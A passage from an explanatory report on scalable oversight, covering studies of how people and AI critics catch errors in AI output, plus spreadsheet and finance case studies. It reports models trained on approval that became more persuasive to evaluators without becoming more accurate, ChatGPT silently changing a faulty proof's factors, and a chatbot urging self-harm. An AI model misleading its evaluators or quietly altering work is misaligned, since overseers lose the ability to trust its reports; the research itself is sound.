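Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results, or 39%. The share varied greatly between tasks.

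| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different classes of tag | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops people from classes if they attend more than one | 3 of 12 |
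| Timetable | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |

The researchers give no matching figure for the visible defects and say only that participants readily identified them. Participants could hardly have missed them, since they had to get the checks to pass and the comment told them what was wrong. The contrast therefore shows how much such warnings help, but not how often people would have noticed an empty bill without them.

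The researchers also did not rate the defects by severity. The defect that participants fixed most often would have cost members money, which fits the idea that worse errors are easier to see. But the equipment defect could list a broken machine as working, and two thirds of the participants with that task did not fix it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often they only ran the supplied example again or told the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, for instance by entering a charge and an equal refund. In five of those cases they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In most of the misses, the participant, like the reviewer of Heartbleed, never thought of the test that would have exposed the problem.

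More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

These were small exercises with planted defects, and 23 of the 36 participants described themselves as intermediate. One participant reported putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Someone responsible for a real billing system would have more reason to be careful, but also far more code to read.

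### Confidence and accuracy

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. If a company asked for a second review only when the first reviewer's confidence was 3 or lower, it would recheck just nine of those 43 programs.

Feedback improved participants' work more than their sense of how well they had done. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their programs had performed. In the next three, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that increase may have come from practice. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

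Two other signs were more informative. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks whose defects they fixed, although part of that time must have gone into fixing them. They also rated their checking as more thorough on those tasks. Measurements of gaze and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. If this effect is real, making an AI system more reliable also makes people less alert to its remaining errors, because it removes the obvious failures that prompt them to check.

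However, the evidence for it is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants also fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible one, so if their alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not 9%. Most of the contrast comes from the 9% figure, and chance may explain much of why it is so low.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

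Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* collects research on how it affects people who supervise AI agents. People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when they have to take over.

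Deferring to an AI system is often sensible, which makes the habit hard to break. If the system is right 99 times in 100 and the overseer can't tell which answer is wrong, she will be right most often by accepting every answer, but she will then catch none of the errors.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could do better than that. They asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose an answer, discussed the question with an OpenAI chatbot and then chose again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

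Conversations with the chatbot raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the chatbot had originally got wrong. 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer to that question, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. Only 40 participants, about a fifth of the 192, reached the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the chatbot told them.

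Half of the participants first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer. Reading them did not significantly change overall accuracy, but these participants did better than the others on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better pay. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and supporting argument by an early version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so again they did no better than if they had accepted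 every answer.

After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of the later recruits, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for existing beliefs, would have this effect. An official who checked the trial data in the pest plan and found it accurate would trust the plan more, even though the fatal mistake was about a different insect.

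Ten other people answered the same questions by searching online without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that human checkers would be more useful if they finished their research before seeing the AI's answer. If they are right 73% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. Somebody would still have to settle the disagreements, but they would include most of the AI's errors. In practice, checkers would disagree with a smaller share of the wrong answers, because questions that are hard for an AI system are often hard for people too.

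Earlier research had been more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who consulted an imperfect AI model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. This suggests that some of them succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on everything else. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right and a person knows the answers to 8 of the other 25, together they can score 83 without the person judging any of the model's arguments.

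That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know, and would disappear if a system knew everything its overseer did. But this explanation doesn't account for all of Bowman's results. People who consulted the model also outscored it on a reading comprehension test, where they could have contributed something other than stored facts.

### Training on people's approval

None of these studies compared an AI system's errors before and after training on people's approval. By the selection argument, such training could make the remaining errors harder to see. Overseers' lapses could then lead to more lapses, because a developer may use their careless approvals to train the next system.

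*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether ordinary training has this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's approval. One small language model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve set problems. The researchers trained both to score well on an automatic stand-in for human approval, then compared how well people judged work the models produced before and after the training.

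For the passages, they tried two stand-ins, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes by visitors to a public website that compares chatbots. For the programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

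| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts that were wrong** | | |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 43% | 59% |
| Passages, website votes | 41% | 48% |
| Programs | 31% | 46% |
| **Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted** | | |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Passages, website votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

The lower half of the table covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares the same questions. The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests on them. In one of the two passage settings, their verdicts on the model's answers after training were less accurate than chance.

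The three-minute time limit must have contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one, so evaluators had to rely largely on the model's argument. The test was harsh, but an overseer with six minutes for each of ten thousand actions would be in a similar position.

A stronger objection is that the training was faulty. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88% of the questions had no answer in what was left. The stand-in for human approval was never given the passage, so it could reward the model only for answers that sounded correct. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

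Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the approval score rose while accuracy fell. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the score. When they returned to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the original pattern may also have depended on the older model. They tested only the setting based on website votes and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

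*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that shortened inputs are common where computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because real people don't have time to check every answer against a long document. The critics answer that Wen and colleagues never mentioned either choice in their paper and presented the training as standard. The critics also found shortened inputs in about a third of the problems in the programming experiment, but would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

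Neither side denies that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. They disagree about why the models changed. The critics argue that this was not ordinary training, and they have the better case. The critics also accept that training for approval gives a system an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions.

In one version of the passage experiment, the model could find the right answer and its scorer could check it, and training for approval made the model more accurate. In the other version, neither was possible, and the training made the model more persuasive but no more accurate. Nobody tested the case in between, where the model can find the right answer but the people judging it can't confirm it. A superhuman system working on a difficult safety question might be in that position.

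### Judges who already knew the answer

Experts who know the question well can still easily reject an AI system's work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested advanced AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that outside scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. Those scientists then graded what the agents produced.

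The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. The original authors rejected both papers unambiguously. In a repeat with a different model and different supporting software, the agents failed in the same ways.

Unlike the other checkers, the original authors had worked on the same question, so they had a good idea of what an answer would need to contain. Someone who checked only whether the agents' code ran would have found much less to object to. Bowkis and colleagues had proposed a test of this kind.

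The researchers chose this method partly because they consider ordinary blind peer review overstretched and inconsistent. If they are right, reviewers who had never worked on the problem could have rated the same two papers more highly. But scientists may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, and two papers are a very small sample.

The rejections are encouraging because they show that the failures of AI agents in mid-2026 were obvious to the people best placed to judge them. They are weaker evidence about whether people would catch a single hidden mistake in otherwise good work, as are the rejections of badly flawed papers in the peer-review experiments.

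### Systems far beyond the checker

None of the AI systems in these experiments was superhuman at its task. The researchers knew the right answers and created a gap between system and checker by choosing checkers who lacked time or specialised knowledge. This is a reasonable way to compare methods of checking, or to see whether checkers catch a smaller share of errors as the gap widens, but it covers only errors that somebody can recognise.

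Some of the successes would probably not carry over to a much stronger system. In Recchia's first study, people often caught the chatbot's errors because it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would fail against a system that was competently deceptive or consistently mistaken. The scientists who rejected the agents' papers could draw on their own work on the same questions, but an overseer will have no such work to draw on when nobody has answered the question before.

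The checkers' weaknesses seem more likely to carry over to superhuman AI work. People were confident in work they had not tested properly, and confirming harmless details made them trust the rest. A more capable system would give them more correct details to confirm. Organisations can counteract some of this by having people do their own research first, or by telling them what kind of fault to look for, which helped the code reviewers a lot.

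None of the errors in these studies would have led to a disaster; misjudging a Lojban sentence, for example, harms nobody. The researchers also did not compare mild errors with serious ones of equal difficulty. The results therefore provide evidence about how often errors look correct, but almost none about whether the most serious ones are obvious.

These experiments bear on Shlegeris's argument that overseers mainly lack time, which assumes that more time brings people closer to the truth. In Recchia's second study, 20 minutes of research raised the average probability that participants gave to the right answer, but when the AI was wrong, the research made them more confident in the wrong answer. Specialists with a week might do much better than freelancers with 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues recommend measuring whether more time helps or hurts when the checker starts out believing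 the wrong answer.

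## How well AI critics find serious errors

Recchia's freelancers were no more accurate when GPT-4 gave them a list of points to investigate. An AI critic, an AI system that people use to find faults in another system's output, can point to the mistake itself.

Heartbleed shows how that could make a subtle failure obvious. A careful programmer can read the seven steps and notice nothing wrong, but if told that "nothing here checks that the stated length is true", the same programmer can confirm the flaw in a minute.

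### Early critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write criticisms of short summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who worked alone. The criticisms also helped when people had deliberately made the summaries misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, although their own summaries were harder to criticise. The results suggested that models could detect some flaws that they didn't describe.

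Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one as a reviewer would. The critic learned from these examples. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

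### Errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a test built from 83 recent papers containing 91 real errors. Each error had led to a correction or retraction, and the paper's own authors had acknowledged it. The best of ten AI models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported were on the list, so it reported about 15 other problems for each listed error it found. Son and colleagues counted all of those as false alarms, which is strict, but when specialists examined some of the models' reports, they found misunderstandings typical of students.

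By June 2026, scores on one part of SPOT were much higher. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, PAT, on 29 errors they selected from SPOT, all in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. PAT divides a paper into sections, gives the harder ones more computing time, has a separate AI reviewer check each section and then merges the reports. It found 26 of the 29 errors. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 without this procedure.

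| Critic | Errors it looked for | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| o3, one attempt | All 91 | 21% |
| o3, at least once in four attempts | 37 in equations and proofs | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 29 in equations and proofs | 55% |
| PAT | The same 29 | 90% |

Jayaram and colleagues list 21.1% as the earlier record, which makes the progress look greater than it was. That figure covers all types of error, including duplicated images, and o3 was already much better at finding errors in equations. Jayaram and colleagues also marked the answers less strictly, accepting any description equivalent to the known error, and one of them checked every mark. Some of the retraction notices may have been in Gemini's training data, and PAT searches the web before it finishes a report. Even so, a critic that finds most of these errors does far better than the human reviewers who missed about 70% of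 the major errors planted in medical papers, though the papers and errors were different.

The 90% is a catch rate and doesn't measure how often PAT complains about sound work. Two computer science conferences that let authors run PAT on their papers before submitting them provide some evidence on that. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey. At the more theoretical conference, 12% of respondents said PAT had found a theoretical error that took them over an hour to fix, compared with 35% at the other. One respondent described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". But only 56% at the more theoretical conference and 65% at the other thought the comments were mostly or entirely factual. Only the authors confirmed these errors, and those PAT had helped may have been more likely to reply.

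### Old flaws in well-read software

In a harder test, Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including programs that experts had examined for decades (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without exposing the problem.

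There is no catch rate for this search, as with other searches for errors that nobody planted. Security contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This suggests that few of those reports were false alarms, but the model had already screened its findings before people saw them. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic published its account, so it withheld the details and outsiders could not check most of the claims.

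Developers confirmed and repaired the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. Flaws of this kind are unusually easy to confirm, because the critic can supply an input that makes the program crash or read memory it shouldn't. A maintainer can run the input and see what happens without trusting the critic or following its reasoning, and can dismiss a false alarm in minutes.

These discoveries count against the idea that severe errors are obvious to people, since skilled readers had overlooked them for decades.

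### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In mathematics, formal proof checking is an even stronger test than a crash. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and proofs for a small program to check. If that program accepts a proof that has no extra assumptions or placeholders for missing steps, the formal theorem is true as stated, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

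A person still has to judge whether the formal theorem matches the intended claim. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a tank never runs out of fuel. She states the theorem as "the starting amount minus the amount used is always at least zero" and declares both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so in Lean, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0. Her theorem is therefore true however much fuel the engine burns, and proving it doesn't show that the tank never runs out.

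This judgement can be fairly easy when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page proof about the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses Lean's standard library definition of the function. An expert can check that statement far more reliably than the full proof.

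A Lean certificate also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 the first is 1 and the second is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think the original argument was sound.

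Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. In another, the paper and the Lean code use different arguments to reach different bounds. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two separate proofs.

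That mismatch is mostly harmless for an overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters if other researchers reuse an unchecked step from the paper.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, made a more serious objection to another OpenAI result. In October 2026 the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework underlying much of particle physics, "exists", which roughly means that it can be defined rigorously. OpenAI described this as part of a famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit pointed out that the official problem description explicitly rules out a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. He says OpenAI proved only the weak form. Woit is a hostile critic, but his objection doesn't depend on a mistake in the Lean code. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he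 adds that the physicists who assessed the work mainly checked that the code agreed with the written claims. Code can pass that check even if the written claim doesn't address the question people care about.

### The 722 manuscripts

The zeta proof was one of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published two months earlier, included a Lean certificate for every result. About 42% of the October results had a complete one.

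Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Accounts of who found the errors conflict. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

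The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because nobody could have read more than a fraction of the work in those first days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He was mainly concerned about the majority without Lean certificates. Errors can also spread between manuscripts. Leech and colleagues note that a proof about whether equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

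The appearance of the manuscripts was a poor guide to whether they were right. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already on sale, about the results. Its reply described at least one of the prominent ones as "a serious hallucination". Somebody who can't follow the proof can't tell from the criticism alone whether it is correct, but a Lean certificate for the right statement would settle the question.

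### Critics that miss what the author missed

A critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models and 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a plan is unsafe or a model is lying. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of a model and those of a group of three people.

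Suppose two checkers each get 35% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second will be wrong on 35% of the questions the first gets wrong. That share rises to about 62% with a correlation of 0.41, and to about 74% with 0.60. So a person would correct nearly two fifths of a model's errors, and a second model would correct about a quarter. Shi and colleagues chose questions that both people and models found hard, so the overlap may be different for other work.

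People lost part of that advantage when AI helped them. Without help, groups of people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet suggested possible answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. Accuracy fell similarly with a different method that used Google's Gemini. People's accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with one method and 84.9% with the other. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the change, but the result fits Recchia's finding that people trust an AI's wrong answer more after examining it.

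The kind of help may matter. Sonnet offered answers for people to choose from, whereas Saunders's critic offered only objections.

Using different critics can reduce the overlap in the errors they miss. On SPOT, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations in four attempts but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images but less than 5% of the errors in equations. o3 had the highest average score, so someone choosing a single critic on that basis would have missed every duplicated image.

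### False alarms and work that nobody can test

Running a weak critic many times can also catch more errors, but it takes more of the overseer's time. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a critic that reports ten problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the one that matters. After ten readings, a person has about 100 complaints to examine, and on average one of them is the critical error. If each complaint takes half an hour to check, one paper takes more than a week of work.

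The value of such a critic depends on how easily people can dismiss its mistakes. A computer can test a hundred supposed crashes overnight, but a committee could need months to assess a hundred objections to a safety argument, and it might reject the correct one. PAT's best catches fell between these two cases in how hard they were to check. In one paper, it constructed a counterexample that exposed a fatal gap in the main theorem, and a specialist can check a counterexample without repeating the search that found it.

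Many objections to the plan for sterile insects would also be testable. If a critic suggested that the pest breeds with a wild pollinator, an entomologist could put the two species in a cage and find out. But if it suggested that farmers would stop taking other precautions once the pest was gone, the ministry could only debate the claim. Developers, too, could only debate a critic's objection that a safety assessment relied on a false account of how AI systems behave.

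### What keeping up would require

Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, an AI research organisation, is optimistic that checkers can keep pace. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), she proposes training specialised AI systems on large amounts of safety data to search for situations where another system fails. One such search found a rare case where a chatbot told a distressed user to cut herself. Anyone can recognise that failure once the search finds it. She says less about failures that still look harmless after someone points them out.

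Critics would have to improve quickly just to hold the number of missed errors steady. If AI systems produce ten times as much work with the same rate of severe errors, a critic that used to miss 10% of those errors must miss only 1%. Better systems may make fewer errors, but by the selection argument, the remaining errors could be harder to find.

Objections would also have to remain easy to confirm as the work becomes more advanced. In an encouraging example from formal proof, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint. No comparable method exists for checking most plans and advice.

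Developers would also need some critics that they never use in training, because the selection argument applies to AI critics too. A separate critic could reveal errors that the training critic misses, provided it doesn't miss the same ones. Developers could test it on planted errors with each new generation of models, paying particular attention to severe errors.

Such tests would still use only known errors, as SPOT does. The flaws that Mythos found are better evidence that a critic can find errors people have missed, but they come from a field where a crash can prove to a sceptical maintainer that the critic is right.

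## Financial models that passed expert checks

If a spreadsheet formula leaves out a row, the spreadsheet still shows a total, and the total usually looks reasonable. Banks, governments and researchers base large decisions on totals like this, and auditors have tried to measure how often the totals are wrong.

### How many spreadsheets contain errors

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects intensive audits of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using. The auditors, most of them from commercial firms, found errors in 94%. In laboratory studies, people building spreadsheets got about 4% of cells wrong. Even if each formula had only a 1% chance of being wrong, a result that depended on 100 formulas would have a 63% chance of relying on at least one error.

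More thorough audits find errors in more spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), an earlier review by Panko, reports errors in 24% of 367 audited spreadsheets, but in at least 86% of those in the latest audits, which used better methods.

Estimates of how many spreadsheets contain serious errors vary widely. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), figures from two professional auditors suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called a "show stopper". The accounting firm KPMG counted only errors that would matter to decision makers and found them in 91% of the spreadsheets it audited. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) warns that auditors define significant errors differently and that the spreadsheets they see may be unusually suspect or important. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010) describes an inspection in which three people found a single error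 that would have cost over $1 billion.

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found 60% of the errors on average. Complex errors were much harder to find. In one study, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 40% of them found any given error among the harder seven, and fewer than 10% found the hardest three. Panko does not break down detection rates by how serious the errors were.

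In another experiment, people working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If teammates had missed errors independently, three people would have found about 95%, so they must often have missed the same ones.

### JPMorgan's risk model

In early 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The model estimated value at risk, the most the portfolio was likely to lose on all but its worst days. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8% when the correct answer was 9.5%. The bank's task force described the error in January 2013, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the error had lowered the portfolio's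 estimated value at risk.

A risk committee approved the model, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, although an internal review group called its spreadsheet calculations "error prone". Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. A US Senate subcommittee, quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, found that the same man developed the model, at the portfolio manager's request, and ran it.

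The new model cut the calculated risk by half overnight, which should have prompted questions because the traders were still building up their position. The faulty formula was one of several flaws in the model, so it may not explain the whole drop in calculated risk. Another of the bank's risk models indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, which was about right.

By the end of March, traders outside the bank, who had not seen the spreadsheet, had noticed that somebody was making enormous trades and had begun to bet against him, according to CLU CERF, a forecasting centre at California Lutheran University. JPMorgan's chief executive called the matter a "tempest in a teapot". On 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, which eventually grew to about $6 billion. The bank also stated in its quarterly report that its disclosure controls were effective, according to an order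 by the SEC, the American securities regulator.

The error in the formula weakened a warning that could have stopped the traders sooner. The formula did not choose the trades, though, and the bank might have lost the money even with a correct one. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems as poor.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on debt

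Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) reported that growth drops sharply in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of a year's national output. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, they calculated average growth of −0.1% a year when debt was above that level. Herndon, Ash and Pollin calculated 2.2% from the same data in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013).

The famous mistake was a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries alphabetically in the dataset. Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with each fault separately and in combination, and found that this mistake alone made little difference, although the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) traces the negative growth figure to it.

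| Calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| All the data, with each year counting equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip only | 1.9% |
| Some post-war years left out | 1.9% |
| Each country counting equally | 1.9% |
| Years left out and countries counting equally | 0.3% |
| Those two choices and the slip | 0.0% |
| All of these and a small copying error | −0.1% |

Most of the error came from two choices that each had little effect alone. Reinhart and Rogoff left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without saying so in the paper. For New Zealand, this removed three years of rapid growth and one of steep decline, leaving only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because they also gave every country equal weight, that one year counted as much as Britain's 19 years with debt above 90% of GDP. A reviewer who tested either choice alone would have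 found that it changed average growth by only 0.3 percentage points.

The *American Economic Review* published the paper in an annual issue of conference papers that did not go through its usual refereeing. Many people examined the paper afterwards, but the data on the authors' website did not show exactly which years and methods the paper used. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the result. His teacher Robert Pollin at first assumed that the student, not the two eminent economists, had made a mistake. Herndon asked the authors for their working spreadsheet and received it on 4 April 2013. He and his teachers published their criticism 11 days later.

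By then the paper had influenced policy for three years. In 2013 the US House of Representatives passed a budget plan that cited it as the only evidence on how high debt affects growth. Reinhart and Rogoff had been more careful than some of their supporters, since, as the New Statesman noted, they claimed an association and did not say that debt caused slow growth. They admitted the spreadsheet slip but defended their weighting, and Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 years in one country may not provide 19 times as much evidence as one year in another. In the corrected figures, growth was still about one percentage point slower above the 90% debt level than in the 60–90% group. Nobody can say how much government spending the paper changed, since many of the politicians who cited it had other reasons to want cuts.

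### Ratings of mortgage securities

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the most damaging fault in the ratings of some mortgage securities was an assumption about how likely borrowers were to default together. Suppose five people each have a 5% chance of defaulting on a loan, and an investor loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the investor loses money about once in 3.2 million cases (0.05^5). If the borrowers always default together, the investor loses money 5% of the time, which is 160,000 times as often.

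Real loans lie somewhere in between. Rating agencies, the firms that grade how safe a debt is, used a formula called the Gaussian copula, in which a correlation of 0 means that the loans are independent and a correlation of 1 means that they move as one. For the five loans, it gives these results:

| Correlation | Chance that all five default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 4,400 |
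| 0.8 | about 1 in 94 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

Every row gives each borrower a 5% chance of default, so an expert who checked the loans one at a time could not tell which row applied. Checking one at a time had the same limit for the ten AI safety papers that shared an unproven account.

The securities had two layers. A bank first pooled thousands of mortgages, many of them subprime (made to borrowers with poor credit), and sold ranked claims on the payments. The lowest-ranked claims took the first losses, and the highest usually received the top rating, AAA. Banks then gathered claims rated BBB, several grades lower, from many such pools and again divided the payments into ranked claims. This second product was a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and the agencies rated most of it AAA.

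In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) reports that the rating agencies assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same kind. This assumption counted the benefit of diversification twice. Each pool already held mortgages from many regions, so combining pools added little protection. The main remaining risk was a nationwide fall in house prices, which would hurt every pool at once.

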